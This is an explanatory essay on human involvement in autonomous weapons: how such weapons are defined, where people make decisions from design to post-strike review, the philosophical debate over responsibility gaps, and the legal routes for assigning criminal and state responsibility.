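# Human involvement in autonomous weapons: responsibility, correcting malfunctions and commanders' control

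## What is human involvement in the use of a weapon, and what is it for?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once a person has activated it, can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Such weapons are older than the current debate about artificial intelligence. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the United States Navy developed against airborne threats such as missiles, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have since adopted it. Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that militaries have so far used such systems mainly against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Better sensors and machine learning are now widening the range of both targets and places.

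Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. In November 2026 they gave their experts another two years to work on rules, as Anews reported. "Human involvement" is the broadest term in these talks. It covers everything people do to decide on, limit, supervise or stop a weapon's use, before or after they activate it. Those who insist on it commonly give three reasons: somebody can bear responsibility for the result, people can prevent or correct errors, and commanders can use the weapon as they intend. Whether these reasons call for the same kind of involvement depends on which tasks the machine does and which are left to people.

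### What makes a weapon autonomous

Once activated, the weapon attacks when its sensors detect a match with a target profile, a set of sensor characteristics such as a radar signature or the heat and shape of a type of military vehicle. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that the person who activates the weapon has therefore chosen a kind of target, but will probably not know which target of that kind will trigger the strike, or precisely when and where.

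A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense, because its operator picks the particular target and fires, even if software helps with the flying. A weapon also doesn't qualify just because it can navigate by itself or lock on to a target that a person has already picked. Software that recommends targets to people doesn't make a weapon autonomous either, because the software doesn't apply force. The American Project Maven, for example, uses image recognition to mark objects in video and satellite pictures for analysts, and Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-references telephone, imagery and location data to flag possible targets. Sari writes that at least one human decision always comes between such decision-support software and an attack, though he adds that this decision may be reduced to confirmation. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous therefore depends on what triggers the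 force, and is a poor guide to how much thinking a person did beforehand.

The limits of the definition took years to negotiate. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record in September 2026, just before the experts adopted their text, that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers built it for. The chair also said that a weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning an attack have themselves picked out the particular enemy formation it is sent against, but inside if they have named only a class of targets and the weapon finds the individual targets itself.

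That line can be hard to draw in practice. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, which draws on an investigation by The New York Times, operators steered the drone towards the station, and its onboard software then chose which object to hit, apparently the propane tanks.

Whether landmines count as autonomous weapons is disputed. The ICRC considers them unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Sari and many in the experts' group exclude them because a mine merely reacts, without choosing among possible targets, and because a separate CCW protocol already covers mines.

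### One attack from design to review

People can be involved at any stage of a weapon's life. Japan's *Possible outcome of 2019 Group of Governmental Experts and future actions* (2019) lists the stages that earlier talks had identified: political direction, research and development, testing and certification, deployment and training, command and control, use and abort, and assessment afterwards. An imaginary attack with a munition modelled on the Israeli Harpy can illustrate these stages. The munition flies to an area its users have fixed, searches for radar emissions, compares what it detects with a library of hostile signatures and attacks any match without further human confirmation.

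The designers make their decisions before anyone knows where the munition will be used. They choose which signatures go into the library, how close a match has to be, whether the munition carries a radio link, and what it does if it finds nothing. A commander cannot later recall a munition that has no link. Boutin (2021), in *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggests that some of the critical human decisions may have to move to the early stages, since the operator of a system that acts faster than a person can think can exercise little judgement at the moment of firing.

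The state's testers and lawyers review the weapon next. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, a draft since replaced by the text of September 2026, added realistic simulations and training for everyone in the chain of command. Testers might find, for example, that the munition confuses two kinds of radar, and the buyers could then send it back or restrict its use. Commanders and operators decide little at this stage, but what they learn in training limits what they can judge later.

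The commander plans the attack and sets the type of radar, the search area, the hours of operation and the number of strikes, or decides that a different weapon would be better. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies directly to these decisions. Its rule of distinction allows attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians, civilian objects, or fighters who are wounded or surrendering. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm attackers expect is excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. The rule of precautions requires them to take all feasible steps to spare civilians, including verifying that the target is lawful.

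A military radar is an easy case for distinction because it is a military objective by nature, so its legal status is unlikely to change between launch and strike. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts such objects with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but has returned to purely civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. A target profile for that model of bus would match it both while it carried soldiers and after it returned to civilian use.

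The operator enters the commander's limits and then launches, or holds back if something in the area has changed. With a munition like this one, that is the last decision anyone makes before the strike. Lawyers disagree about how much people must have settled by then. The ICRC holds that they must have settled everything, because nobody intervenes after activation. Users therefore have to judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period, would be lawful, and they can do that only under strict limits. Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to the particular object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it before the weapon has found that object. If he is right, either a person has to stay in contact with the weapon or the machine has to do part of the verifying, and the ICRC holds that people cannot delegate legal determinations to a machine.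 The disagreement matters much more for vehicles on a road that soldiers and civilians share than for an isolated military radar.

While the weapon is in flight, the operator can do only what its design allows, which may be to watch and cancel the attack over a radio link, or just to wait. Nobody makes a decision at the moment of the strike unless the weapon needs approval. Afterwards, the commander can investigate, report what went wrong and suspend further launches. The operator can describe what the screen showed, and the designers can correct the signature library. The GGE draft recommended, but did not require, that states review a weapon again whenever a modification significantly affected how it identifies, selects or engages targets.

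### Approval, veto and no contact

How the weapon's users arrange its supervision determines what the operator can do between launch and impact. If a human had to approve each strike, the munition would find a radar, send back what it had detected and wait for a decision. Military writers call this having a human "in the loop". The United States Department of Defense has a class of semi-autonomous weapons that comes close to this. According to the definition Boutin quotes, these weapons may engage only individual targets or specific target groups that a human operator has selected.

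Under supervision with a veto, or "on the loop" control, the weapon goes ahead unless the operator stops it, so an operator who is distracted, unsure or a second late has in effect consented. According to the ICRC, operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, and many of these weapons are fixed in place.

When people have no contact with a weapon after launch, as with the Harpy, they are "out of the loop". They are involved only through design, testing, planning and activation, which they may do carefully or carelessly.

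Governments have not agreed to treat the "loop" labels as legal classes, according to Outlook India, and human approval can provide less control than it seems to. Boutin observes that when a machine has sifted millions of data points in a split second, the soldier who must accept or reject its choice has little information and little time. Operators also come to trust such systems too much, a tendency known as automation bias. Boutin finds it unclear whether the power to approve or override is enough for "meaningful human control", the usual phrase for human involvement of sufficient quality. States and scholars dispute the exact standard.

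### Japan's three purposes

In a working paper sent to the United Nations, Japan (2024) gives three purposes for human involvement in the use of a weapon. It can serve as a basis for attributing responsibility for the weapon's effects. It is also important for preventing or correcting errors, malfunctions and out-of-control behaviour. Most importantly, in Japan's view, it should ensure that commanders and operators can operate weapons as they intend. To do so, they need a responsible chain of command, sufficient information about the weapon and room to exercise an appropriate level of judgement.

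In its 2019 paper, Japan named only responsibility and the correction of errors, and linked both to "meaningful human control". Five years later it used the looser term "human involvement" and added the commander's intention, which it ranked first.

The order makes sense from a military point of view. Japan counts both attacks on civilians and attacks with no military rationale as unintended engagements, and a responsible military wants neither. A munition that hits a decoy is wasted even if no civilian is harmed. But a weapon that does what its commander intends protects civilians only if the commander intends to obey the law. Japan therefore states the duty to comply with international law separately, and treats the illegality of an act as a different issue from the illegality of the weapon.

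Being responsible for a death is more than causing it. Suppose the munition mistakes a civilian weather radar for a military one and kills a technician. The munition caused the death, and so, less directly, did the engineer who compiled the library, the commander who drew the search area and the operator who launched. Whether any of these people is responsible usually depends on what they knew or should have known, and on whether they could have acted otherwise. Having to answer for the death is different again, because it requires a superior, a court or another state that can demand an account and impose a consequence. An engineer may be responsible for a careless entry in the library and never be questioned about it, while a state may have to answer for the strike although no individual committed a crime. The munition is only a cause, because nobody can call it to account. "Premise" is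 therefore the right word in Japan's paper, since involvement does not by itself make anyone responsible, but without it there may be nobody who could be.

Japan concedes that IHL does not explicitly state the concept of human involvement, but Japan still requires it for practical reasons. Without human involvement, a system may not operate as its users intend and may cause unexpected harm to civilians. It may also attack in a way that makes it hard to identify the commander or operator responsible. Japan also argues that IHL places obligations on the parties to a conflict, not on individual machines, and that only humans can be held responsible for breaches of it.

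The argument from the risk of unexpected harm would weaken if weapons became more reliable, and Japan itself limits its doubts about their compliance with IHL to "at least in the present moment". The argument about whom the law binds would hold however reliable weapons became. But it does not settle how much the person using a weapon must know or be able to do, because somebody who merely switches it on is also a human being whom the law binds.

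Japan's policy for its own forces leaves a similar gap. Japan does not intend to develop lethal autonomous weapons that "operate completely without human involvement", but it welcomes weapons with some autonomous functions, which it expects to reduce human error and save manpower. The radar-hunting munition flies alone, but people designed and tested it, planned its use and launched it, so it is not clear that it operates "completely without" human involvement.

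The purposes also concern different moments of the attack. Having a named officer authorise the launch may be enough to ensure that someone answers for it. Stopping a malfunction in flight requires a radio link or a mechanism by which the munition disables itself. The munition can reflect a commander's intention only through design, testing and planning, nearly all of which happens before launch.

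Some critics object to autonomous weapons on the separate ground of human dignity, arguing that a machine should not select a person to kill, however well it does so. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly warned of "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines", according to Arab News' *‘A moral red line’?*. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that Spoljaric called such targeting systems morally repugnant. A weapon that never malfunctioned, did exactly what its commander meant and could be traced to an accountable officer would serve all of Japan's purposes, but would still face this objection if its targets were people. The objection barely applies to the radar-hunting munition, even if it serves none of those purposes, because its target profile describes equipment.

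## Can anyone be morally responsible for what an autonomous weapon does?

Human involvement can provide a basis for attributing responsibility, as Japan wants, only if the people involved can be fairly blamed. Fair blame usually requires that a person had control over what happened and knew the relevant facts, or at least had the chance to know them. An operator who launches the radar-hunting munition without looking at a map that marks a civilian weather station meets both conditions. If the map omitted the station and she had no reason to doubt the map, she does not meet the second. Courts apply their own tests for criminal and state liability, so a person can deserve moral blame without having committed a crime.

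### Machines that learn

A responsibility gap is a situation in which a harm seems to call for blame but nobody meets the conditions for it. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argued that learning machines create such gaps. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what it will do, and she accepts responsibility for the result when she uses it as the manual describes. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame, because nobody expects candles to explode.

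Sometimes nobody is to blame even when a machine doesn't learn. Matthias imagines a technician who steers a Mars rover by radio, with a twenty-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Society bears the loss from such accidents. He then imagines a rover that steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was and avoids ground that looks like the difficult parts. If this rover drives into a hole, no operator sent it there, and the programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gathered on Mars. The same applies to a lift that learns the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive. A system that learns by trial and error in service has to make errors to learn, so an error doesn't prove that anyone built it badly. A neural network also contains no list of rules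 that an engineer could read beforehand. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept the responsibility gap.

His argument fully fits only a weapon that goes on learning in the field. The radar-hunting munition's fixed library gives its users something like a manual. A drone whose neural network stops learning before delivery is a harder case because nobody can read its rules, but testers can measure how often it errs, which gives a commander part of the knowledge that blame requires. Even for a machine that keeps learning, Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. Most of the later replies build on the point that someone can lack control over what a machine does and still control whether anyone uses it.

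### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who should stand trial if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. He stipulates that nothing malfunctioned. The machine had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, and a human who acted on them would face a war crimes charge. His argument has five steps:

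1. A side fights justly only if it is possible to hold someone morally and legally responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers of a sufficiently autonomous weapon are not responsible, because they can neither predict nor control its choices.
3. The commander is not responsible, because orders influence the weapon's choices without determining them.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
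5. Since nobody else is left, it is unethical to use such weapons.

Sparrow bases the first step on respect. He writes that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided on their deaths and why. There is also a practical reason, since nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying those responsible. But Sparrow accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents in war, so he condemns a weapon only if it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes. His argument therefore depends partly on how often nobody could be held responsible, and he gives no estimate of this.

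He gives two reasons for excusing the designers. First, if they warned buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the buyers took over the responsibility. Second, if the weapon learns, blaming its designers is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The first reason only moves responsibility to the buyers. The second is stronger, but it covers only what the designers could not have predicted, and they decided to let the weapon keep learning after they handed it over.

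The third step is the most disputed, and Sparrow himself makes a large concession about it. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells will land off target, and remains responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow grants that officers might likewise be responsible for what autonomous weapons do if autonomy meant only that people cannot always predict the weapons' actions. He thinks that future weapons will be autonomous in a stronger sense, choosing targets for reasons of their own, though he admits that this sense "must remain somewhat mysterious". He considered the autonomous weapons of 2007 still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray, and the same is surely true of the radar-hunting munition.

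Sparrow argues that a machine can be punished only if it can suffer in a way that moves other people. If engineers built such a robot, he says, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so there would be no point in sending it to war in a soldier's place. His main critics accept that the machine cannot be blamed.

To show how a gap in responsibility could arise, Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to fully control them but are too immature to bear the blame. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, think the comparison proves the opposite. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out, as are his adult lieutenants. Simpson and Müller accept that there was a gap when two ten-year-old boys murdered the toddler James Bulger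 in 1993, on the assumption that the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. The cases differ in what the adults could foresee. Kony knew what armed children would do, and a commander who releases a weapon with a known tendency to kill the wrong people is in a similar position.

Sparrow agrees that requiring a human to approve each lethal attack would avoid the problem in the short to medium term. He doubts that the requirement would last, because combat is getting faster, enemies will attack the radio links, and any state that drops it will gain an advantage. He also asks whether we can still blame a pilot who fires on a target that a computer has wrongly marked as hostile. Approval therefore avoids the problem only if the person approving can judge the target independently.

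### Blame in a chain of command

Sparrow considers the candidates for responsibility one at a time and dismisses each for lack of control. But almost nobody in an army has full control over anything. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military hierarchy distributes responsibility among decision-makers at different levels and limits the autonomy of those below. If armed forces use autonomous weapons within this hierarchy, the weapons' creators and the civilian and military superiors can share responsibility for what the weapons do. A minister who approved the weapon, a general who allowed its use near towns and an officer who drew the search area too wide would each have controlled part of what happened.

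A commander could be at fault for keeping an autonomous weapon in service after bad test results, even though the weapon is guilty of nothing. Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* discusses a similar failure involving a human soldier. Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq, took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and six-year-old sister. Schieman recounts that the army had waived Green's criminal record to enlist him, and that before the murders he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill. Schieman holds that Green's leaders were at fault for leaving an obviously dangerous man in his post, and that their blame is more or less independent of his. He expects the burden on commanders to grow with autonomous weapons, because they will need more competence and foresight to use them properly.

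A defender of the responsibility gap can reply that Green's superiors had warnings. Spreading responsibility through a hierarchy helps when several people have each been somewhat careless, but if the minister, the general and the officer all did their jobs well and the weapon still bombed the column, there would be no fault to distribute.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, therefore looks for something that even a careful commander controls. In his example, a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets, and the drone bombs surrendering soldiers because it misidentifies them. Under his demanding definition, a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she did not.

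A commander who orders a reliable drone to bomb a particular compound controls whether the compound is hit. If she instead sends a drone to patrol a region, she does not control whether it bombs a particular group of soldiers, since under slightly different circumstances it would have attacked someone else, or nobody. But she does control whether there is a drone over the region that might bomb someone, which Himmelreich calls a probabilistic outcome. He compares her to a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. The killer cannot control which of them dies, but is obviously responsible.

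The commander, unlike the killer, meant well. Himmelreich responds with the example of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to rescue an injured climber, knowing the risk, and loses both the climber and a ranger. She has to explain her decision and perhaps apologise, even if she made the right choice and deserves no blame. Similarly, he argues, a commander who had a real choice about using the drone is always answerable, but is to blame only if she was reckless or negligent.

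Himmelreich sets out three claims that cannot all be true: the commander does not control the particular bombing, responsibility requires control, and she is responsible for the particular bombing. He gives up the third and holds her responsible for taking the risk instead. Suppose two commanders take the same risk for the same reasons, and only one of the drones happens to meet surrendering soldiers and bombs them. On Himmelreich's view, both commanders are responsible for the same thing. But Sparrow wanted someone to be responsible for the deaths, and the soldiers' relatives would learn why the commander sent the drone but not why it bombed these men. Someone who finds this unsatisfying could instead give up the claim that responsibility requires control, and trace responsibility for the deaths back to the decision to launch.

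### Unpredictable weapons and unforeseeable harms

Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, treats unpredictability as grounds for blame, whereas Matthias and Sparrow treat it as an excuse. On Miller's account, politicians and commanders are morally responsible for the unjust harm a weapon causes if they deployed it when they knew, or should have known, that it would behave unpredictably and might kill many people. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

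Miller uses "collective responsibility" to mean the responsibility of people who act together. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, a drone films him, analysts study the footage, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. The killing is their joint action, and they are jointly responsible for it. This account fits a drone crew well, because its members know what they are doing together. It is less clear that an engineer who trained a network years earlier is acting jointly with an officer she has never met, though she can still be at fault for hiding what she knew about the network's weaknesses.

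Miller also argues, in a journal article of the same year, that unpredictability comes in degrees. It may be slight if the weapon cannot learn during a mission, and it matters less if the warhead is small, the range is short and civilians left the area long ago. People settle all of this before launch, so the care they take then affects how likely harm is and how much blame they deserve for it.

The best case for the view that nobody is responsible is a harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Suppose that a drone had been tested on thousands of surrendering soldiers without error, and that it then bombed a surrendering column because sunlight on wet white flags resembled muzzle flashes. Himmelreich would say that the commander could foresee some kind of mistake, since no weapon is perfect, and that we should expect more foresight from people who make decisions about life and death.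 That seems enough to require an explanation from her, but it is not enough to blame her, because she knew no more than the user of any weapon knows and had no particular reason not to use the drone. Miller's argument doesn't show that she is to blame either, unless it is reckless to use any weapon that people do not fully understand. In that case, the argument supports a ban, as Sparrow wanted.

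So there can be a real gap in blame. But freak accidents also happen with artillery, and Sparrow excuses those, so anyone who counts the gap against autonomous weapons in particular has to show that unforeseeable failures would happen regularly with them. This is plausible for weapons that keep learning in the field or that armies use in places unlike those where they tested them, but much less so for the radar-hunting munition.

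Some philosophers would make a person answerable regardless of fault. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that the holder of a prestigious office should accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, as a condition of holding that office. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, defend a no-fault duty to answer for harm because the person in charge had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They write about AI agents in general, but a commander who sets a weapon's limits before launch has the same kind of opportunity. Both proposals would give victims' relatives someone to question. Neither makes that person deserve blame, however, and punishing her would be unfair in the way that worried Sparrow about officers.

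### Four different gaps

It helps to treat answering for what an autonomous weapon does and deserving blame for it as separate problems, because in this debate one often occurs without the other. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four gaps and trace them to organisational and legal causes as well as technical ones.

Matthias and Sparrow describe the culpability gap, in which people have legitimate excuses for a harmful outcome. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large organisations produced such gaps long before AI, because so many people contribute to each result. They worry that people who can count on an excuse will take less care, that victims will go without compensation, and that the public will look for a scapegoat. Human involvement can narrow this gap by giving particular people clear duties that they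 can fulfil or neglect, but it cannot close the gap when everyone has fulfilled them. Adding an operator to approve strikes helps only if she has real power over the outcome, since otherwise she is just a convenient person to blame.

A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain to one another what they did and why, as when a doctor cannot give a patient the reasons for a computer-assisted diagnosis. Human involvement could do much to narrow this gap, because a commander who planned an attack herself can explain her choice of area, time and target profile. She may still be unable to explain why the software matched a particular vehicle to the profile. Explaining that would require usable records from the weapon as well as a person in charge.

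In the public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from public authorities, for instance because technical experts at private companies now make the decisions. Adding an operator to the control room would make almost no difference. To obtain an explanation, legislators or independent investigators would need access to test results, contracts and strike records, much of which armed forces keep secret.

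The active responsibility gap arises before anything goes wrong, when designers and users are unaware of their duty to prevent harm or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. Human involvement can come closer to closing this gap than the other three, because the remedy is for people to do their jobs properly. This requires engineers who look for dangerous failures, testers with the authority to reject a weapon, and commanders who understand its limits. Closing the gap would also make unforeseeable harms rarer, since diligent people foresee more.

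### Can a death be nobody's fault and still be acceptable?

Simpson and Müller think that some gaps in blame are real but harmless. In their example, engineers have to build a bridge to a required level of reliability, called its tolerance level, and inspectors have to check that they did. If the bridge then collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, perhaps nobody did anything wrong, because a stronger bridge would have wasted money that was needed elsewhere. Simpson and Müller think that weapons could have tolerance levels too. Engineers who fell short of the level, commanders who used the weapon outside its limits and officials who failed to regulate it would all be to blame. But if the level allowed for, say, one attack on a non-combatant for every hundred on combatants, there could be civilian deaths for which nobody was to blame.

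They defend this by comparing two ways of reducing risk. Imagine 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so that about 40 will die. One policy would cut the deaths to 11 by making 19 million people much safer and exposing the other million to greater danger. Many people would object that it sacrifices the few for the many. Another policy would remove the risk entirely for half the population and halve it for the rest. About 10 people would die, and nobody would be worse off. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can resemble the second policy, because the attacker's soldiers are out of danger and the enemy's civilians are safer than they would be if a human army attacked. They require that the risk to those civilians be lower than with an all-human force and as low as is technically feasible.

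If both conditions held, it would be odd to reject the safer weapon because its rarer mistakes were nobody's fault. A civilian has more reason to care about surviving than about having someone to blame. But Simpson and Müller call whether the first condition holds a deep and difficult question. A lower risk per attack could still mean a higher risk overall if governments attacked more often once their own soldiers were safe. Also, the officials who set a bridge's tolerance level answer to the people who cross it, while the civilians at risk from a weapon usually live under the enemy's government and have no say. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that deflationists underestimate the other gaps. A weapon could meet both conditions and still leave relatives and citizens without an explanation.

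### An impossibility theorem

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) try to establish mathematically when accountability becomes impossible. They divide responsibility for an outcome into shares that must meet four conditions. Only those who causally contributed may receive a share. Nobody's share may exceed the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given what they did and knew. At least one share must be more than trivial, and the shares must add up to 1.

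The theorem applies only to groups that contain a feedback loop of humans and machines, each reacting to the others. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure a machine's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let *A* be the lowest such product among the machines in these loops, and *n* the number of members in the smallest loop. No member of that loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − *A*, so the members' shares of responsibility for those outcomes add up to at most *n*(1 − *A*). If *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, that total is below 1 and the four conditions contradict each other. With three members, the threshold is about 0.67. At *A* = 0.7, their shares add up to at most 0.9, which leaves at least a tenth of the responsibility unassigned.

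The proof also assumes that each machine's behaviour blends following human wishes with following its own policy, that anyone who affects an outcome can foresee it to some extent and vice versa, and that the feedback settles into a single stable pattern. The second assumption fits a military supply chain badly, since an engineer may influence a strike years later that she could not have foreseen. The third is doubtful in combat, where an enemy is trying to disrupt the pattern.

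More oddly, under the feedback condition Tibebu and Shemtaga count an arrangement as governable, however autonomous the machine is, if the weapon receives its orders and then acts without further contact, because there is no loop. The radar-hunting munition therefore meets the condition. A drone swarm that adapts to its operator's vetoes while she adapts to the swarm forms a loop of two with her, which has a threshold of only 0.5, and might fail. The theorem therefore does not support the common view that weapons out of contact with people are the worst for accountability. The model also allows machines to hold shares of responsibility, so responsibility could count as fully allocated even when most of it lay with a machine that nobody can call to account.

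An army would find the limit on shares of responsibility the hardest condition to accept. Under it, an officer who knowingly took a 5 per cent risk of bombing surrendering soldiers could bear at most 5 per cent of the responsibility if it happened. Miller would hold her responsible because she knew the risk and took it. If Schieman is right that the blame of Green's leaders did not reduce Green's own, blame also need not add up to a fixed total. Tibebu and Shemtaga note that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. A United States Army regulation that Himmelreich quotes goes further and makes commanders "responsible for everything their command does or fails to do". Under that rule an army can always name someone responsible, but only because the rule does not limit commanders' blame according to what they could foresee.

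## Who can be held legally responsible, and how is fault established?

To convict a commander of a crime, prosecutors have to prove that she committed a particular act in a particular state of mind. A United States Army regulation makes commanders responsible for everything their command does, but a criminal court could not convict her on that basis alone. A claim against her state has to show that the state broke a rule of international law, but it doesn't require anyone to be guilty of a crime. Both kinds of case require evidence of what happened, which is usually held by the army that used the weapon.

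Suppose that a commander orders an operator to launch an autonomous munition, which will patrol a road for two hours and attack any vehicle that matches its target profile. Nobody can recall it after launch. It destroys a bus and kills twenty civilians. The law treats this differently depending on what the commander and the operator wanted and knew:

- In the deliberate attack, the target profile describes the bus, because both of them want to kill the passengers.
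- In the gamble, the profile describes an army troop carrier. Both have read test results showing that the munition sometimes mistakes this model of bus for the carrier, and they know that buses use the road. They hope to hit carriers and launch anyway.
- In the accident, the profile also describes the carrier, but the munition never confused the two vehicles in realistic tests, and the army had checked that the road was closed to civilians. The bus driver took a wrong turn, and an odd reflection from the wet roof misled the software.

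Existing law provides three ways to assign responsibility. Prosecutors can charge the people who carried out the attack, they can charge a superior who failed to prevent or punish the crime, and other states can hold the attacking state responsible. The law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed a fourth, "war torts", which would require states to pay for the harm even if nobody had committed a crime.

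| Route | Deliberate attack | Gamble | Accident | Does it need a human near the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War crime by the attackers | Guilty | Lawyers disagree | Not guilty | Yes |
| Command responsibility | Superior guilty if she knew, or should have known, and did not act | Depends on whether the gamble was itself a crime | Not guilty | Yes, a subordinate who commits a crime |
| State responsibility | Responsible | Responsible | Lawyers disagree | No, if the state's forces used the weapon |
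| War torts (proposed) | State pays | State pays | State pays, in the broader version | No |

"Near" here refers to how much a person knew about the attack. An officer who chose the bus as a target a week earlier, from a thousand kilometres away, is near enough to be convicted, but a soldier who presses the launch button without knowing what the munition will look for may not be.

### War crimes

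Two treaties define the crime of attacking civilians, and they require different acts and states of mind. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions covers attacks committed "wilfully" that cause death or serious injury. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC), covers intentionally directing an attack against civilians, whether or not it hurts anyone. In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) point out that prosecutors who rely on the Protocol must therefore prove that the attack caused the death or injury. They expect this to be harder when nobody can reconstruct how the software reached its decision. The obstacle seems small in the case of the bus, because the operator launched the munition that killed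 the passengers, whatever went on in its software.

Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that the people who use an autonomous weapon perform the attack, even if it hits civilians because the weapon failed. This would counter a defence lawyer's argument that the munition, not the commander, attacked the bus. Gaeta separates the act of launching an attack from the circumstance that makes it criminal, which is that the target was civilian. If a malfunction causes that circumstance, the people who launched the weapon still performed the attack, as they would have if a faulty shell had hit the bus. The ICC's official list of the elements of each crime supports her, because it treats directing an attack and the civilian status of the target as separate requirements. This would make little sense if "directing" already meant "aiming at civilians".

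Some criminal lawyers think that a machine can perform a criminal act, because they count any physical movement as an act, willed or not. Gaeta sides with those who reply that an artificial intelligence system "does not act, but it is acted upon". She also mentions a Tesla that ran a red light near Los Angeles in 2019 while its Autopilot system was steering, and killed two people in another car. An American court convicted the driver. The use of Autopilot apparently made no difference, because the driver still had a duty to watch the road. But an operator has no such duty after launching a munition that cannot be recalled, so the comparison fits supervised weapons better.

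If Gaeta is right, all three versions of the story include the criminal act, and guilt depends on the state of mind. The deliberate attack meets both treaties' requirements for state of mind, as would an attack by a commander who didn't want to kill civilians but was practically certain that she would.

The gamble is reckless, meaning that the person foresees that their conduct may cause a forbidden result and takes that risk without justification. The ICRC, in its commentary on the Protocol, interprets "wilfully" as including recklessness but not ordinary negligence, and the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same view. As Gaeta understands the tribunal's judgments, to be guilty an attacker must intend the attack but need only be reckless about whether its target is civilian. On that reading, the commander and the operator are guilty.

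The Rome Statute is less favourable to prosecutors. Its general rule requires "intent and knowledge", and a person knows of a consequence only if she is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Spadaro (2023) notes in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that the ICC's appeals judges have taken this to mean virtual certainty. Many scholars conclude that recklessness is not enough. Others would admit *dolus eventualis*, a concept from continental European law that covers someone who foresees a result as likely and accepts it. If the ICC agreed, a commander who thought a weapon was likely to hit a bus and accepted that outcome could be guilty, while one who sincerely trusted that it would not happen might not be.

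The dispute would matter less if the Rome Statute contained a general crime of indiscriminate attack, since IHL forbids attacks not directed at a specific military objective. But neither treaty defines such a crime separately, and courts that have punished indiscriminate attacks have treated them as attacks on civilians. The Rome Statute does criminalise attacks on military targets when the attacker knows that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive, but only in wars between states. That crime is hard to apply to the bus, because the passengers did not die as a side effect of a strike on a carrier.

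Even a court that accepted recklessness as sufficient fault would have to decide whether the risk was unjustified. Foreseeing some errors would not settle this, because every artillery officer foresees that some shells will go astray. Bo and colleagues find no agreed standard for how precise or reliable an autonomous weapon has to be, so the court would have little basis for judging the commander's choice.

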